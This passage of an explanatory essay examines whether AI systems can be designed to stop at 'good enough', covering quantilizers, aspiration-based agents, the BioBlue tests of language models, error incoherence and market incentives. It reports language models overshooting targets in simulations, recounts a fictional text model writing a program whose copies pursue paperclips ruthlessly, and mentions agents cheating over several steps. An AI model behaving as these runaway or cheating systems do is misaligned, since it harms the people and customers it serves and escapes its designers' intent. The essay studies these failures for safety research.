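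Yudkowsky and Soares add that the question may be moot, because nobody knows how to give a modern AI *any* goal or disposition robustly. If that is right, developers can't rely on making an AI lazy, but it is also harder to predict what they will get instead. Yudkowsky and Soares's last reason is that firms won't want lazy AI because it is less profitable.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

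Some researchers have tried to design machines that optimise less. Jessica Taylor proposed one such design, the quantilizer, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), presents the quantilizer as a way to make satisficing precise.

1. It starts with a trusted distribution, which gives the probability of each possible action. This might be how likely a person would be to take it.
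2. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
3. It keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, such as the best 10%.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

Suppose a bakery asks an AI for a plan to raise its profits. A trusted manager would be equally likely to suggest any of 10,000 plans, one of which uses an additive that would turn out to poison customers. The AI's utility function measures only profit, and the poisonous plan ranks highest because the additive costs almost nothing. A maximiser is certain to choose that plan, whereas a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks at random from the best 1,000 plans, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing it.

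The general result follows from step 4. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. Let *D*(*a*) be the original probability of action *a*, *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer takes it, and *h*(*a*) the harm it does, which is never negative. Then

∑ *Q*(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) ∑ *D*(*a*)*h*(*a*).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, as long as the trusted person rarely takes them.

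A smaller *q* gives better plans but a weaker guarantee. In the table, the bakery's plans have profit scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the poisoning would lose 5,000 points.

| *q* | Plans to pick from | Average score | Chance of poisoning | Average score after allowing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 95 | 1 in 1,000 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99.5 | 1 in 100 | 49.5 |
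| 0.0001 | 1 | 100 | Certain | −4,900 |

With *q* = 1, the machine just imitates the manager. Reducing *q* to 0.1 adds 45 points to the average score, but reducing it further to 0.01 adds only 4.5 and makes poisoning ten times as likely.

Choosing *q* = 0.1 is efficient for the designer, who cares about the customers, since it has the highest figure in the last column. A defender of the argument about inefficiency will therefore call the choice efficient, but the machine's utility function includes only profit. By that measure, the machine nearly always turns down better plans it has already identified. It is working exactly as the designer intended, so it hasn't made a mistake. Like Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter, it needn't share the designer's reason for building it that way.

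*When to use quantilization* restates two more of Taylor's results. An agent that gives any action more than 1/*q* times its trusted probability can't have an equally good guarantee, because all the hidden harm might be in that action. Among agents that respect this limit, a quantilizer gets the highest expected utility. An agent that subtracts a penalty for unusual actions and maximises what is left has no such guarantee, because it also tends to settle on a single action.

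Quantilizing also helps with the problem of the hard-working servant. A satisficer may build a maximiser because the result would be good enough, but MIRI points out that building a maximiser isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the trusted person would build one only once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 will build one at most once in 100,000, even if that is the best way to raise its utility.

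### When the guarantee is not enough

The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick will probably be fine, but a thorough search for the "best" apple by some faulty measure might consider only bad ones. The paper also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. Records of what bakery managers do might be adequate for a bakery, but there are no records of people doing things that people can't yet do. Someone who wants a machine to find a completely new kind of medicine may have to choose between a distribution that doesn't include the answer and one that nobody has good reason to trust.

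A good distribution is less reassuring when the machine makes many decisions. If each decision independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 decisions is about 63%. For the trusted manager, whose chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 per decision, it is about 10%.

The problem is worse if the disaster takes several steps. Suppose it requires three unusual choices in a row, and the manager makes each of them one time in ten, causing the disaster once in 1,000 attempts. If each of those choices has the highest expected utility at its step, a machine that quantilizes one step at a time with *q* = 0.1 will make all three every time. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions under an extra assumption about how costs are related. It gives a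 way to compute the policy in polynomial time, so the calculation stays manageable in principle as the problem grows, but the designer still has to find a distribution to trust.

Hidden benefits can cause trouble too. Suppose one of the manager's plans has an enormous hidden benefit and another has an enormous hidden harm, so that they cancel out on average. If the good plan scores low on profit and the harmful one scores high, the quantilizer discards the good plan and keeps the harmful one. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects can be unlimited in both directions, only plain imitation has a guarantee. If the hidden benefits are unlimited but the harms are capped, either imitating or maximising may be best, depending on the size of the cap.

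Quantilizing is therefore best suited to tasks where a result somewhat better than a person's is enough, and where the main danger is a rare harm that the utility function leaves out. *When to use quantilization* says it would be nice if some important tasks were like this, but that experiments are needed to find out. Taylor's results still show that people can, without contradiction, design a machine to stop short of the best plan it has found.

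### Aiming at a number

Aspiration-based agents, which Jobst Heitzig and colleagues designed to hit an exact target on average, don't need a trusted distribution. *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* illustrates the method with a household robot that shops for apples.

The robot's target is an average of 2.5 apples. It starts at home and can stay there, walk to the market, or take the bus. If it walks, it is certain to reach the market. The bus has a two in three chance of arriving before the market closes, and if it is late, the robot comes home with nothing. At the market, the robot can buy one or two packs of three apples.

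The robot works out the lowest and highest average it could get after each first step, then finds the value in each range closest to its target.

| First step | Lowest average | Highest average | Value closest to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Next, it picks one step whose closest value is no higher than the target and one whose closest value is no lower. Suppose it picks staying at home and walking. It then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target. If it walks with probability 5/6, it gets 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 on average. When it reaches the market, its new target is 3, so it buys one pack.

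Suppose the robot picks the bus instead. The bus can give it an average of exactly 2.5, so it takes the bus for certain. If the bus is late, the shopping trip is over, but otherwise the robot needs a new target. Its old target of 2.5 was a quarter of the way from the lowest average for the bus to the highest, so its new one is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. To reach that average, it buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4. Since it reaches the market two times in three, its overall average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

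The same method works for longer sequences if the target is achievable and the robot's model of the world is right. The robot never looks for the best shopping trip.

However, plans with the same average can have very different outcomes. If the robot chooses between walking and staying at home, it ends up with either three apples or none. If it takes the bus, it gets none a third of the time, three half the time and six a sixth of the time. Either plan may suit a household that shops every week, because the differences will roughly even out, but they wouldn't if the robot were controlling the dose of a dangerous drug.

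The robot also misses its target if its beliefs are wrong. If the bus actually has only a 50% chance of arriving in time, the robot will average 1.875 apples. A maximiser with false beliefs makes mistakes too, but for this robot the mistake undermines the guarantee that was the main reason for using the design.

A less obvious weakness is that the robot has to calculate what a maximiser would achieve. It finds the highest possible average for each step by working out the results of a policy that gets as many apples as possible. It doesn't follow that policy, but if someone sets its target to 6, it will walk to the market and buy two packs, as an apple maximiser would. The design therefore relies on people choosing moderate targets and on nobody changing them.

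The method doesn't seem to need much more computing than maximising does. Even in Dima and colleagues' version for several quantities, the time the agent needs to prepare for a task grows only in proportion to the number of possible steps and results. They also point out that the decision transformer, an existing kind of trained system, aims at a particular expected return instead of the highest one, so aiming at a number isn't limited to hand-written decision procedures. But a system trained to aim at a number may not do so reliably in new situations, and we can't work out whether it will from a proof about shopping robots.

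### Can trained models stop at enough?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can keep to a target. They ran GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku ten times each in several simple simulations. At each of the 100 steps in a run, the model received the current numbers, its earlier actions and their rewards, and replied with how much to consume or harvest.

In one simulation, two models each had to keep a single level near a target, much as a body keeps its temperature steady. The level changed randomly by between −5 and +3 at each step, and the model could raise it by consuming something. The model earned a point for each unit it consumed, but if the level was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference. Both models mostly succeeded, and they waited for the level to fall when it was too high.

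A second simulation had two such levels, each with its own target, and both models sometimes let one level rise far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for about 40 steps, then began raising the second level when it was already high enough. That level ended 227 above its target of 100, while the first ended 5 above its own. In another run, the amount the model consumed per step grew from 15 to 20 to 25 and eventually to 325, and the second level ended 10,978 above its target.

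This looks like the behaviour of a paperclip maximiser, but the model was losing points heavily. Consuming 325 units earned it 325 points and added about 3,250 to the penalty at each later step. A competent maximiser of the total score would have stopped long before. The failures do resemble "runaway optimisers", as Pihlakas and Kuriakose say, but the model wasn't optimising anything.

The models also did badly when they had to divide limited effort between two goals. At each step, they could split up to 10 units between two totals, which started at 110 and 120. The rewards for adding to a total shrank as it grew, and the models separately lost points for letting the totals drift apart. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began well but put everything into the first total from the eleventh step onwards, finishing with 1,076 and 154. By the simulation's formula, this earned it about 254 points before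 penalties, while finishing with 615 in each would have earned about 337. It lost another 460 points for the imbalance at the last step alone. Telling the models to balance the two goals helped but didn't prevent such failures.

GPT-4o mini had the opposite fault in a simulation about harvesting food that grows back. In one run, the stock was at its maximum of 20 by the end, and the model kept harvesting two, three and four units in turn. It could have harvested five every time without reducing the stock. The model left food uneaten for no apparent reason, but this is hardly a counterexample to the argument about inefficiency, since it probably failed to notice that it could take more.

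Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The models may have been copying the pattern of their own recent answers, which would fit both the repeated two, three, four and the steady climb from 15 to 325. They may also default to "more is better" under uncertainty. Or developers may train models on a simple sum of separate rewards. Ten units for one goal can then earn the same reward as five for each, so training doesn't encourage balance. Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose training models with rewards for each goal that shrink as that goal is met. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

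This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, for Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that restraint will be fragile, because the models understood the task and managed it for a while, then failed. Pihlakas and Kuriakose didn't report how often each failure occurred, and they chose the runs they describe in detail to illustrate the failures. The reward for consuming may also have encouraged the models to consume too much. Both models are small and date from 2024, and much more capable models have appeared since. Although the models had trouble with two targets, they succeeded with one, which suggests that "enough" isn't an especially difficult idea for a trained system to act on.

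### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Whether more capable models will behave like maximisers depends partly on what kind of mistakes they make. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, such as always picking the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and variance is the inconsistent part, such as picking a different answer each time. The paper calls variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

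Suppose two machines are meant to keep a room at 20°C. One always heats it to 23°C, so its bias is 3, its variance is 0 and its mean squared error is 9. The other heats it to 17°C half the time and 23°C the other half. Its average is correct, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 9 and its mean squared error is also 9. The first machine acts as if it had the wrong goal, while the second doesn't consistently aim for any temperature.

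The paper tests Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 hypothesis that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently and are harder to describe as pursuing a single goal. If he is right, failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like determined pursuit of the wrong goal. In an artificial test environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew larger.

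This goes against Yudkowsky's prediction that sufficiently optimised agents will look coherent to us, but less directly than it seems to, because a larger share of inconsistent errors doesn't necessarily mean more of them. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 3, and a large one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2. Variance's share of the error rises from 25% to 67%, but both components fall, and total error drops from 12 to 3. The large model might seem much more like a competent maximiser than the small one, even though its remaining mistakes are less systematic.

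The BioBlue runs also show that the two kinds of error can be hard to separate. Within a single run, a level that climbs for 60 steps looks like the pursuit of a wrong goal. But some runs went well throughout, and others went wrong at different times and in different ways, so someone comparing the runs would count part of the same failure as variance.

Neither kind of error is deliberate restraint. A model that sometimes overheats the room and sometimes underheats it isn't aiming for a temperature that is merely good enough, and nobody should rely on its inconsistency for safety. *The Hot Mess of AI* weakens the assumption that training must turn capable systems into single-minded maximisers, but it gives no reason to expect satisficers.

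### Asking for a better answer

A system may not need aims of its own to produce an optimiser. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story about a text model that has no wants, memory or plans. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. He then asks for a better way, and it writes a short program that prompts the model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

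In one version of the story, the owner reads the program and decides not to run it. In the other, he runs it, and the copies of the model that the program calls gradually organise themselves into something that pursues paperclips ruthlessly. The model never had this goal. Its training had made it good at finding answers, and a program that keeps working on the problem is a good answer to the owner's question.

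The story is fiction, and its disastrous version depends on a long series of things going right for the program. But it shows that a designer can't make a system safe simply by removing its goals. The first answer would have got the owner his paperclips without trouble. The program appeared only because he asked for something better, so the pressure to optimise came from him.

It also suggests a difficulty for quantilizers. Their protection against building a maximiser depends on the trusted person rarely building one. If programmers routinely write programs that set an AI to work on a problem until it is solved, this will be common in any distribution based on their behaviour, and a quantilizer that imitates them will have little reason to avoid it.

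### What buyers pay for

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that AI companies wouldn't train their systems to be lazy even if they could, because tenacious agents are more profitable. They give OpenAI's o1 as an example of a tenacious agent. The paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that optimise less strongly for their target. The method rests on the theory that finding a way to cheat takes more optimisation than finding the intended behaviour. But the paper argues that it would limit an agent's planning on every task, including those where cheating isn't a danger. It predicts that performance would drop significantly and that the method probably wouldn't be worth using.

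The same paper is more favourable to limiting how far ahead a system learns to plan. In short-sighted training, developers don't adjust the system according to results beyond a certain time, so training doesn't reward elaborate schemes whose benefits come after that. The paper cites work by Farquhar and colleagues in which this method, combined with feedback on whether each step seemed sensible, prevented language-model agents from cheating over several steps. Short-sighted training doesn't have to make the system worse at short tasks, so a firm might accept some limits on optimisation even if it rejects others.

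Customers usually want a system that works hard until it reaches their target and then stops. A household that asks for ten apples doesn't want a thousand, and a firm that pays for computing by the hour doesn't want an agent to spend a week improving a report that was good enough after a day. The market can therefore reward tenacity without rewarding unlimited maximisation. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a system trained to be tenacious may not stop where the customer would like, which is again a prediction about training.

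The market is less helpful when a mistake mostly harms other people. In the bakery example, the poisoning would do 5,000 points of damage, and *q* = 0.1 was the best choice. Suppose only 50 points of that damage would fall on the bakery. After subtracting its own share of the damage, the bakery can expect about 95 points with *q* = 0.1 and 99 with *q* = 0.01, so it will prefer the riskier machine. For the bakery and its customers together, that machine is no better than imitating the manager.

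A law that made the bakery pay for all the damage would remove this incentive. But it wouldn't show anyone how to train a very capable machine that keeps to *q* = 0.1, and that is the part Yudkowsky and Soares think is hardest.
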